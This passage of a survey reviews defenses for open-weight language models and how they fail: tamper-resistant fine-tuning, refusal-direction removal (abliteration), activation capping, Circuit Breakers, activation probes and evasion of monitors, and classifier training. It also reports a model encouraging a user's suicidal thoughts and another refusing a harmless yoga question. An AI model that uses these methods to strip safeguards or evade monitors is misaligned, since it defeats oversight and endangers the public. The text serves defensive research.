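| Coupling | – | SEAM, SDD |

Every formula represents the attacker in a limited way, through a largest permitted change, a set of activations at the time of the defense, a short simulated attack, or a relationship between two gradients at particular weights. Zloczower and colleagues point out that nothing holds an attacker to these assumptions after release. For example, SEAM's gradients may point in opposite directions at weights w, but training moves the model to new weights where they may not.

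### Crossing a flat stretch

A simple example shows how a defense can look strong in a test and fail against a slightly different attack. Suppose the error on harmful answers is nearly flat for a distance d around the released weights and drops steeply beyond that. With slope s and learning rate η, each training step moves the weights by η · s, so crossing the flat stretch takes

n = d / (η · s)

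steps. If d = 1, s = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the attacker needs 1,000 steps. A developer who stopped the test after 500 would conclude that the defense had held. At η = 1, the attacker needs only 100. Large learning rates usually make training unstable where the error curves sharply, but on a flat stretch there is little to stop an attacker from using one.

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how the learning rate affects real attacks. They retrained defended versions of an 8-billion-weight Llama model on hazardous biology, stopping each run when the model scored 60% on the WMDP questions or, failing that, after about 510 steps.

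| Steps to reach 60% | η = 0.000001 | η = 0.000005 | η = 0.00001 | η = 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RepNoise | not reached | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | not reached | 126 | 66 | 66 |

At the lowest learning rate, TAR looked almost perfect, with accuracy still only 30.7% when the attack ended. At ten times that rate, it withstood the attack for about 66 steps. Doubling the rate from 0.000005 to 0.00001 nearly halved the number of steps, as the formula predicts, but tripling it from there made no further difference. A model pre-trained on filtered data withstood about 126 steps at the highest rate, roughly twice as many as TAR.

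These figures do not prove that TAR creates a flat stretch. When the steps are small, training follows much the same path at any learning rate, so halving the rate doubles the number of steps on almost any landscape. Rosati and colleagues also used an optimizer that enlarges small gradients, which makes the slope matter less than it does in the formula. Zloczower and colleagues describe flattening as only one possible mechanism and note that TAR's training for refusals does not necessarily flatten the error on harmful answers. There is also evidence that TAR does something close to the opposite of flattening.

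### Running the same attacks again

That evidence comes from *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which retested the published RepNoise and TAR models. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, though they acknowledged that high learning rates could break it. TAR's developers had tested 28 attacks and originally claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

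Qi and colleagues first repeated the original attack on RepNoise with the same model, code and settings, except that they shuffled the training examples so that each run differed slightly. They ran the attack five times at each learning rate. At two of the three rates, the most successful run made the model almost as harmful as an undefended one. They did the same with three of the attacks on TAR. The TAR paper had reported accuracy near chance on the WMDP biology questions after two of these attacks and about 45% after the third. Over five runs, each attack raised accuracy above 60% at least once, close to the original model's score.

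The published numbers were within the range that Qi and colleagues observed, so nobody had misreported anything. But an attacker can run the same job five times and keep the best result, so the average, or a single run, is the wrong thing to report. The attacks succeeded more consistently with a widely used training program than with the developers' own. Against RepNoise, they made the defended model as harmful as the undefended one.

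To find out why some attacks on TAR failed, the team plotted the attacker's error during training. The error rose sharply in the first few steps because the gradients were enormous, and the large updates they produced probably ruined the model. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their entropy loss partly to avoid relying on the first few steps, but TAR still seems to have relied on them. An attack that started more gently avoided the spike and largely restored the model's hazardous knowledge every time. The effect resembles the obfuscated gradients of the image defenses.

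The original paper had reported, but not emphasized, that TAR largely failed against low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a very common, low-compute kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights.

Qi and colleagues also found that the models still contained the harmful knowledge. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning TAR on the ordinary texts it was supposed to remember largely restored its score on hazardous biology. Even without retraining, an early TAR model's accuracy rose from near chance to above 45% when the testers put the questions in Llama's usual chat format and read its full answers. A later version fixed this but became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

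Qi and colleagues compare a good claim to a safe's rating. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and does not cover other tools or longer attacks. The current version of the TAR paper makes a narrower claim than the original. It refers to hundreds of fine-tuning steps and notes that resistance to LoRA and to unfamiliar learning rates varies.

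### Training for longer

A 15-minute rating is useful for a safe because a burglar may not have an hour, but somebody who has downloaded a model can train it for as long as they can afford. Zloczower and colleagues therefore ran the same attack for longer.

Researchers applied six defenses (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to each of four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They then fine-tuned each defended model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, or 3,375 steps, at each of three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. They measured harmfulness and capability at 21 points in each run. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how useful the answers were for the harmful request, and measured capability as the share of 600 general questions the model got right.

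In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, at about the same time as in the undefended model. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended one ended at 0.528. The attack did not always reduce the model's capability. At the highest learning rate, the harmfulness of Llama-2 with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393 while its capability rose from 0.451 to 0.537.

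The count of 72 out of 72 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it includes any increase, and the smallest was only 0.022. VAA, a robust-basin defense that puts extra weight on the safety examples the model handles worst, largely held on one of the four models, Zephyr-7B, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. But the defended Zephyr was also much less capable, and so less able to help anyone, including an attacker. Its capability score was 0.425 before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model, and 0.378 after the strongest attack.

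VAA was designed as an anchoring defense, but on Qwen3-8B it produced something like self-destruction. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 before falling to 0.241, while capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. CTRAP, which is supposed to make the model collapse, did so only mildly on Zephyr, where harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and capability fell from 0.574 to 0.501.

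Each run used a single random seed, and all the attacks used the same data. None of the six defenses uses the information-removal template, so these runs did not test RepNoise's idea. The attack was also simple, since it trained only on harmful examples. An attacker facing a self-destruction defense could mix in ordinary text to preserve the model's abilities, and would probably get a more useful model than these runs produced.

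### TamperBench

Zloczower and colleagues varied how long the attack lasted. TamperBench, the benchmark Hossain and colleagues used to break all 21 of their open-weight models, varies the attack itself. For each combination of model and attack, a program tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, some attacks produced models that looked harmful but could do very little. Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score, for example, fell from 59% to 18%.

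The nine attacks include fine-tuning on harmful examples, fine-tuning on harmless ones, and one attack that alters the model's internal representations without changing its weights. The most damaging attack for 14 of the 21 models was a type of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with ideas from jailbreaks. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning came close, with average harmfulness scores of 0.81 to 0.82 compared with 0.84. Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test. Llama-3-70B reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, and the 8-billion-weight version reached 0.83.

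Of the five published hardened models, only TAR noticeably lowered the worst result, by 0.12. But before any attack, it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Of that gap, 0.08 came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defenses from their papers and applied each to three models. Booster, SDD and two others barely changed average harmfulness after malicious attacks on two of the models. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to less than 0.10, but most of the harmfulness remained. The rebuilt TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the others.

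These tests mostly concern refusals, and the rebuilt defenses used the default settings from their papers, which may not suit every model. Still, the results agree with a review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, which found that papers on tampering defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the most any defense has withstood in outside tests is several hundred.

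### Attacks that need no training

A defense against fine-tuning helps only if the attacker has to fine-tune. If the harmful knowledge is only suppressed, the attacker may need only to stop the model from refusing. Kuo and colleagues tested this with two gradient-free attacks on models protected by TAR and SEAM. Prefilling supplies the beginning of the model's answer. Abliteration edits the weights to remove an internal direction associated with refusal. Both require access to the model itself but no training run, so an attacker would probably try them first.

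The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after abliteration, on three sets of harmful requests.

| Test | SEAM, no attack | SEAM, abliteration | TAR, no attack | TAR, abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2% | 73% | 5% | 26% |
| AdvBench | 0% | 96% | 4% | 62% |
| HarmBench | 1% | 93% | 29% | 33% |

Abliteration raised success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, except for TAR on HarmBench, where the rate was already 29% without an attack. The 16% figure is for TAR on a smaller Llama model. Prefilling alone added only a few percentage points on the 8-billion-weight model.

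The attack counts as successful on a request if any of 96 variants works, which favors the attacker. Ten variants chosen in advance, using a separate set of requests, still achieved 85% of the full success rate on average. TAR had better results, but the defended model scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the original.

SEAM protects only against fine-tuning that follows the gradient toward harmful answers. It failed against abliteration, which changes the weights without following that gradient. The abliterated SEAM model lost only 1.5 points on MMLU.

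Kuo and colleagues propose a patch called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which has the same look-ahead structure as TAR. During training, ART abliterates the model, finds the network layer where this does the most harm, and adjusts the weights to make harmful answers less likely after the edit. On a Gemma model with a billion weights, ART reduced the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49% when used alone, from 80% to 64% when added to SEAM, and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR. Used alone, it also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. On the 8-billion-weight Llama, ART did not reduce the success rate of fine-tuning, which was 76.8% with ART and 76.6% without it.

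The patch helps, but about half of the attacks still worked against the best of these combinations on Gemma. The patch also trains against a known attack, and the record of RepNoise and TAR gives little reason to expect it to resist a different one equally well.

### Longer simulated attacks

If look-ahead defenses fail because they rehearse attacks that are too short, the developer can rehearse longer ones. Doing this with TAR takes a lot of compute because TAR simulates new attacks for every model update. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026) describes PATCHER, a method that simulates a long attack once and reuses the result.

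In each round, PATCHER fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps. The difference between the attacked weights and the original ones is the attack vector, δ. PATCHER then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to reduce

α · L_safe(w + δ) + (1 − α) · L_safe(w)

where L_safe is the error on safe answers and α is 0.5. The first term keeps the model safe after the attack, and the second keeps it safe before the attack. Then a new round begins with a new attack, for 15 rounds in all. The mathematical argument for reusing δ is that it goes out of date slowly. When the learning rate is small, reuse adds an error proportional to the square of the learning rate, while the gap in length between the rehearsed attack and the real one adds an error proportional to the rate itself. The method took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, slightly less than TAR.

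The main test fine-tuned all 1.5 billion weights of a Qwen model for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems. Each figure in the table is an average over five runs.

| Attack success rate after fine-tuning | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 38.8% | 58.6% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 43.4% | 63.9% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 79.6% | 93.5% |
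| PATCHER | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% |

This is a large improvement, and it seems to come from the length of the simulated attacks. PATCHER gave little protection when they lasted 50 steps and much more at 300. Beyond that the gains leveled off, possibly because the simulated and real attacks use different data and diverge. Oddly, TAR did worse than training with no special defense. That comparison comes from PATCHER itself, which used a different model and task from the ones on which TAR had shown its best results.

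PATCHER's training data came from the same collection as the harmful examples in this test. When attacks used examples from another collection, Toxic-DPO, they succeeded 71.4% of the time on AdvBench, only slightly less than the 76.1% for ordinary safety training. Protection also weakened as the attacker used more data. Zloczower and colleagues attacked with 9,000 examples, all harmful, but did not test PATCHER. Until someone tests it against an attack of that size, PATCHER's results fit the earlier pattern of defenses doing well against attacks that resemble the ones simulated in training.

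### Limits on slowing an attacker down

Rosati and colleagues asked whether any defense of this kind could work against an attacker who understands it. They treat resistance as a matter of convergence rate, the speed at which training reaches its goal. In the simplest favorable case, where the error has a single valley, the best methods that use only gradients are guaranteed to come within ε of the lowest error after about

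k ≈ d · √(2L / ε)

steps. Here d is the distance from the released weights to the attacker's goal, and L measures how sharply the error can curve. A developer could try to increase d, but pre-trained models start close to the weights for most tasks, and attempts to move them further away have not worked. Trapping the attacker in a bad valley is also unpromising, because such valleys seem to be rare and hard to find. That leaves L.

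High curvature slows training because it limits the learning rate, η. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature L, each step multiplies the remaining distance to the bottom by (1 − ηL). If η is greater than 2/L, the distance grows with every step and training diverges. The attacker can reduce η, but many language models stop learning at rates below about 0.000001 because the updates become too small to have an effect. With enough curvature, any rate low enough to avoid divergence is too low for the model to learn.

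Their defense, SpecDef, creates this situation without changing the model's answers. It picks a few network layers and multiplies their strongest effects on the activations by a large factor α, then adds a layer after each one that shrinks those effects by the same factor. As a result, the error curves far more sharply when the weights change. Modifying ten layers of a 20-billion-weight model takes less than 15 seconds. With α = 10,000, every attempt to restore hazardous biology knowledge to an 8-billion-weight Llama model by ordinary fine-tuning diverged, at all five learning rates tested. Optimizers designed to cope with curvature did no better once α was high enough.

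However, an attacker who knows about SpecDef can merge each extra network layer with the one it compensates for. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this and did not try to hide the change, because they had proved that a more general attack exists. If a defense slows training by making some weight matrices stretch their inputs by a factor of as much as M, an attacker can reduce this factor to the k-th root of M by adding at most k − 1 layers for each existing one. For example, if M is 10,000 and k is 4, the factor falls to 10, and the model has at most four times as many layers. The work needed to undo the defense therefore grows only in proportion to the size of the model, while the developer can make M as large as they like.

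The proof assumes, among other things, that the network's other components cannot amplify signals without limit. Under these assumptions, changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise the curvature indefinitely while keeping the model's answers the same. Rosati and colleagues conclude that any method that works by making harmful training slow is open to this attack, and that flattening the landscape is even easier to undo. Their result does not rule out defenses that work some other way, such as keeping a fact out of the model's training from the start. That model can train as fast as any other, but someone still has to supply the fact.

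### Accidents and weak attackers

Resistance to fine-tuning may still be useful when people are not trying to break the model. Customers who weaken refusals by accident, for example, have no reason to search for a learning rate that defeats a safeguard. Rosati and colleagues distinguish this safety problem from the security problem of a determined attacker, and recommend SpecDef only for the safety problem.

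Hossain and colleagues tested an intermediate attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. Booster, with its settings tuned against this attack, reduced post-attack harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with each of these defenses.

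## Activations: steering, representation training and probes

A developer who hosts a model can also steer its activations or read them with probes. A third method, representation training, changes the weights so that harmful text produces different activations. Anyone who downloads the model gets the effects of this training, but not the steering or probes.

### Finding a direction

At any network layer, the activation for one token is a list of several thousand numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Texts that have something in common, such as asking for help with a crime, tend to lie off to one side of other texts. The usual way to find out which side is to run the model on two sets of requests and subtract the averages:

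r = (mean of x over harmful requests) − (mean of x over harmless requests)

Here x is the activation at a chosen network layer and token. A developer can add the direction to an activation or remove it:

add: x ← x + r

remove: x ← x − (r̂ · x) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and r̂ · x measures how far x extends along it. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with a harmful average of (3, 1) and a harmless average of (1, 1). Then r is (2, 0) and r̂ is (1, 0). Adding r to a harmless activation of (1, 1) turns it into (3, 1), a typical harmful one. Removing r from either one leaves (0, 1), and the model can no longer tell them apart by this direction.

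In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model, they subtracted the average activations on 128 harmless requests from the average on 128 harmful ones, and kept the one resulting vector that best controlled refusal. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and removing this direction from their activations stopped most of these refusals. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

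Anyone who can edit a model's activations can remove its refusals. An attacker with the weights can make the change permanent by abliteration, the edit that Kuo and colleagues used against models hardened to resist fine-tuning. Abliteration requires no examples of harmful answers. On the HarmBench requests, it succeeded 79.2% of the time against Qwen 7B. Against Llama-2 7B, it succeeded 22.6% of the time with the model's default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 79.9% without it. For open weights, the higher figure is the relevant one because the attacker can leave out the system prompt.

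Later work found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differ. Refusals on safety grounds resemble each other more than they resemble refusals of tasks the model can't do. But steering along any of these directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones too. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes earlier work that found families of directions that can control refusal. None of this helps the defender much, since an attacker needs only one direction that works. The original procedure still works on newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

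*Minionese* also describes a finding that is more useful to a defender. Models seem to represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the activations still represent the request as harmful. A monitor could check the activations for that representation.

### Capping a direction

Adding the refusal direction to every activation is a crude defense, as the yoga example shows. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) proposes activation capping, which changes an activation only when it falls outside a normal range.

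Their direction represents a character rather than refusal. They had three open-weight models answer 240 questions in their usual role as an assistant and while playing 275 other characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. The Assistant Axis is the average activation in the usual role minus the average over the other characters. During a conversation, the developer then applies

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

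where h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and an activation is at 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and moves it up to 5. If it is at 8, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

Lu and colleagues set the threshold τ so that a quarter of the positions in their sample responses fell below it. They applied the cap to 8 of the 64 network layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested it on 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character likely to comply. Without a cap, these produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% and did not lower scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

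At least a quarter of the jailbreaks still work. The jailbreaks came from a fixed collection, and the team chose the cap and the network layers by comparing results on these same tests, so the reduction would probably be smaller against an adaptive attacker. The axis also doesn't measure harm directly. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers.

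Capping may be more useful when nobody is attacking the model. In simulated conversations, models drifted away from the assistant role when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the models about their own nature. In one conversation, Llama encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this. But a cap needs calibrating for each group of users. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds set in English do not transfer to other languages. The cap will alter ordinary answers if a language's ordinary activations lie below the English threshold, and it may not act when it should if they lie far above it.

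### Circuit Breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced Circuit Breakers in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. The method targets the internal states that produce a harmful answer. The team reasoned that the model has to pass through similar states to write that answer, however the attacker words the request. If training diverts those states, the answer should become incoherent even after the attacker has got past the refusal.

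The training program keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison and minimizes

L = c₁ · max(0, cos(h(a), h₀(a))) + c₂ · ‖h(b) − h₀(b)‖

where a is a harmful text, b is an ordinary one, h is the activation in the model being trained, and h₀ is the activation in the original. The later network layers know how to use the old activations on harmful text. The first term turns the new ones until they are at right angles to these, where the cosine is 0, and the max stops the turning there. The second term keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were. Over the course of training, c₁ falls to half its starting value while c₂ rises from zero to match it, so the program starts by diverting harmful states and pays increasing attention to preserving the rest.

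RMU, the unlearning method, has a similar two-part loss, but when Zou and colleagues tried it for this purpose, the training failed to converge.

The choice of training texts matters too. A harmful request would normally make the model refuse, so the states the team wanted to divert would never appear. They therefore removed many of the requests from the training data, leaving only the harmful answers. They also included refusals among the ordinary texts so that the model would keep its ability to refuse.

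In the first tests, the average success rate across nine attacks and a test with no attack fell from 38.1% to 3.8% against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 76.7% to 9.8% against a Mistral model. When the attacker supplied the start of the answer, which defeats shallow refusals, the success rate against Llama fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. Scores on standard tests of ability dropped by less than 1%, although Llama refused 6.2% of ordinary requests, up from 2.2%. The training had used none of these attacks, so it seemed that the method might remove the need to patch models against each new attack.

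### How Circuit Breakers failed

The first published attack to break circuit breakers came a month later. In one of the original tests, the attacker runs the model and can directly set the numbers that represent the input text, without having to find words that produce them. Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of 9.6% against Llama and 15.7% against Mistral. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) improved the attack's settings and reached 51.7% and 57.2%. When they also allowed 20 answers per request, the attack succeeded every time against both models.

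The original results already showed that this attack was faulty, because it succeeded only 80.4% of the time against the undefended Llama, even with unlimited freedom to change the input. Schwinn and Geisler point out that such attacks are unrealistic against a proprietary model and matter mainly for open weights, so their result provides little evidence about how well Circuit Breakers protects a hosted model.

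Attackers who could only type also did well. Zou and colleagues had mostly tested single requests, while *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) tested conversations of several turns. Human red-teamers needed an average of 13.9 minutes for each successful jailbreak of the Llama model with Circuit Breakers. They also succeeded on 70.4% of harmful requests against Cygnet, a version with additional controls on its activations. Zou and colleagues had reported a 0% success rate for every attack on Cygnet except the one that sets the input numbers directly. The average time leaves out failed attempts, and a novice would presumably take longer, but 13.9 minutes is still a short time for a guarantee about weapons to hold.

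Automated multi-turn attacks on Circuit Breakers gave mixed results. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) used one attack, which an automatic grader scored as successful 54.2% of the time, only slightly less than against the original Llama. *D-Judge* (2026) tried five, none adapted to Circuit Breakers, and found that the defense reduced their average success rate from 45.6% to 17.0%. Circuit Breakers makes many ready-made attacks less effective, but it has not stopped attackers who adapt to it, and Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% success rate.

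One likely reason is that the harmful states were less uniform than the method requires. In the original experiments, models trained on one category of harm resisted that category best, and the protection depended on how closely the test resembled the training data. A long conversation may lead the model to a harmful answer through states that the training texts never produced.

Some newer defenses of this kind are tested more harshly from the start. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trained a separate attacking model against each combination of model and defense. Its method reduced attack success on the open-weight reasoning models tested, though according to the paper, other published attacks are stronger.

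### Reading activations with a probe

The simplest kind of probe is linear. It gives each token a score, averages the scores, and turns the average into a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ( (1/n) · Σⱼ w · xⱼ + b )

Here xⱼ is the activation for token j, n is the number of tokens, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If p is above a chosen threshold, the system blocks the request or passes it on for closer inspection. To train the probe, a developer runs the model on requests that people have labeled harmful or harmless and adjusts only w and b.

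Suppose each activation had two numbers, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1, and a request had three tokens with activations (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2). The token scores are 2, 3 and 4, and their average is 3. Adding b gives 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so a probe with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the request.

A probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the model has to compute anyway. In a model with 8 billion weights, each activation might have about 4,000 numbers, so the probe adds about 4,000 multiplications per token to the model's roughly 8 billion. A separate language model that reads the same text has to do all of its own computation, which can double the total if it is as capable as the model it monitors.

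Zou and colleagues compared probes with Circuit Breakers, training both on the same texts. The probe system stopped an answer as soon as the probe flagged a token. On Llama, a linear probe reduced the average attack success rate across five tests from 32.6% to 9.0%, while Circuit Breakers reduced it to 3.1%. However, the attackers did not know about the probe.

### Probes in Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempt to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard to detect because they can look much like requests to secure a program. The team trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly using short requests, and tested them on other kinds of input. The long test inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of them ordinary code.

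The table compares a linear probe, the probe the team selected for further work, and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify the text.

| | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed: attacks in long inputs | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed: attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed: known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
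| Missed: attacks that another model had disguised | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| False alarms: ordinary short requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The linear probe failed on long inputs because it averages its scores over all the tokens. If the three-token request in the example came with 297 tokens of harmless code, each scoring 0, the average would fall from 3 to 0.03 and p from 0.88 to 0.27. The probe would miss the request even though the request's activations had not changed.

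The selected probe scores every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest score, so harmless text elsewhere can't lower that score. But this also gives harmless text more chances to trigger a false alarm. Another probe, which used the peak of a running average, missed only 1.7% of attacks in long inputs but flagged 75.4% of harmless conversations about security. Training on long inputs also worked, but took 22 times the training resources.

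False alarms matter a great deal because attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a million requests would contain 100 attacks. At its measured error rates, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues therefore let the probe decide clear cases and sent uncertain ones to a language model. Sending 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. The selected probe was more than 10,000 times cheaper to run than the language models it was compared with. Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini, and Anthropic uses a probe in its Constitutional Classifiers++.

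Other tests have found even sharper drops on unfamiliar input. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. The paper concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns instead of what makes a request harmful. This is a problem even without an attacker, who could search for unfamiliar input on purpose. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

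### Attackers who know about the monitor

In published tests, optimized inputs have evaded activation monitors and still obtained harmful answers. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four earlier jailbreak detectors against an attacker with full access to the model and to each detector. Three of the detectors read activations and one read gradients. The detectors caught at most 28% of the attacks on Llama-2-7B and none of those on Vicuna-7B, another open-weight model.

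Their own detector, MTK, caught 76% and 85%. It compares a request with stored harmless and harmful ones at every network layer and looks for an unusual path from one layer to the next. An attacker has to make the whole path look normal, which may well be harder than fooling a detector at one place. But MTK ranks the stored requests by distance, and a ranking has no usable gradient, so the attack had to rely on an approximation. Some of MTK's resistance may therefore come from obfuscated gradients, as it did for many image defenses. Someone other than its developers would have to attack it to test this.

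Full access is a realistic assumption for open weights, where the attacker can practice against the monitor in private for as long as they like. Usually they don't need to, because they can run the model without the monitor. The same probe faces a much weaker attacker on a hosted model, where customers see the answers but not the activations or the probe's score. If the weights are secret, they also can't build a copy to practice on.

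Many companies host open-weight models, however, and their customers can download the same weights and train their own probe. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, measured how much this helps an attacker who knows the model and the monitoring method but cannot query the deployed monitor. With its threshold set to give 1% false alarms, an ordinary probe missed 75% of the harmful answers produced by an automated jailbreak search that did not try to evade it. When the attacker trained a probe and developed jailbreaks against it, the deployed probe missed 93%. As with the image detectors, keeping the probe secret gave little protection, because anyone who trains a probe on the same model finds much the same direction.

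The proposed remedy follows Kerckhoffs's principle. The provider draws a random direction from a secret key and fine-tunes the model so that its activations point in that direction whenever it gives a harmful answer. The monitor measures how closely the activations match the direction. An attacker can build a similar monitor, but only with a different key. Attacks developed against such a monitor evaded the real one 37% of the time, and attacks developed against four monitors at once, each with its own key, did no better. The fine-tuning lowered scores on seven tests of ability by at most 2.2 percentage points.

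The improvement is smaller than it looks, though. The search that ignored the monitor still evaded it 68% of the time, and an attacker can use whichever attack works better, so the fairer comparison is between evasion rates of 68% with the key and 93% without it. Aremu and colleagues also make no claim about attackers who can query the monitor.

That last condition depends on what the provider does with an alarm. If the system blocks a flagged answer, the attacker learns which attempts set off the monitor and can adjust the next one. If it only records the alarm for later review, the attacker learns nothing from it but still receives the harmful answer. Silent monitoring therefore suits harms that take many requests, where the provider can close the account before the attacker has everything they need.

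## Inputs and outputs: classifiers around the model

A safety classifier reads text, so the developer can retrain or replace it without changing the main model, whereas a probe works only with the model whose activations it reads. The classifier is usually a language model fine-tuned to judge text instead of answering it. The small filters that failed to stop prompt injections are also safety classifiers, but the ones that Anthropic and OpenAI now use to screen requests about weapons have been tested far more.

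### From a written list to a verdict

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic trains its classifiers. The process starts with a constitution, a plain-English list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. The blocked list includes acquiring, purifying and scaling up the production of restricted chemicals. The team found the allowed list essential for keeping the classifiers from blocking too many harmless requests.

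A language model without refusal training then writes requests and answers for every category on both lists. Software translates and rephrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model invents further attacks. The team adds ordinary requests collected from contractors. The labels come from the constitution, so the developer can cover a new danger by adding a category and generating more examples.

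The first version used two classifiers. The input classifier read the request, and the output classifier read the answer as the model wrote it, because users expect to see text immediately. After each token t, the output classifier estimated the probability s_t that the complete answer would be harmful. If s_t passed a threshold, the system cut the answer off.

Training pushes the scores toward the label of the complete answer. In use, the highest score so far is what counts, since the system can't take back a decision to stop. But training on the highest score alone can be unstable, because only one token in each answer then receives a gradient. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained on a blend of the two:

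p_t = (1 − ω) · s_t + ω · max(s₁, …, s_t)

The value of ω started at 0, so that every token counted separately, and rose steadily to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

### Setting the threshold

A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. For example, refusals on a collection of ordinary multi-turn conversations could rise by at most half a percentage point.

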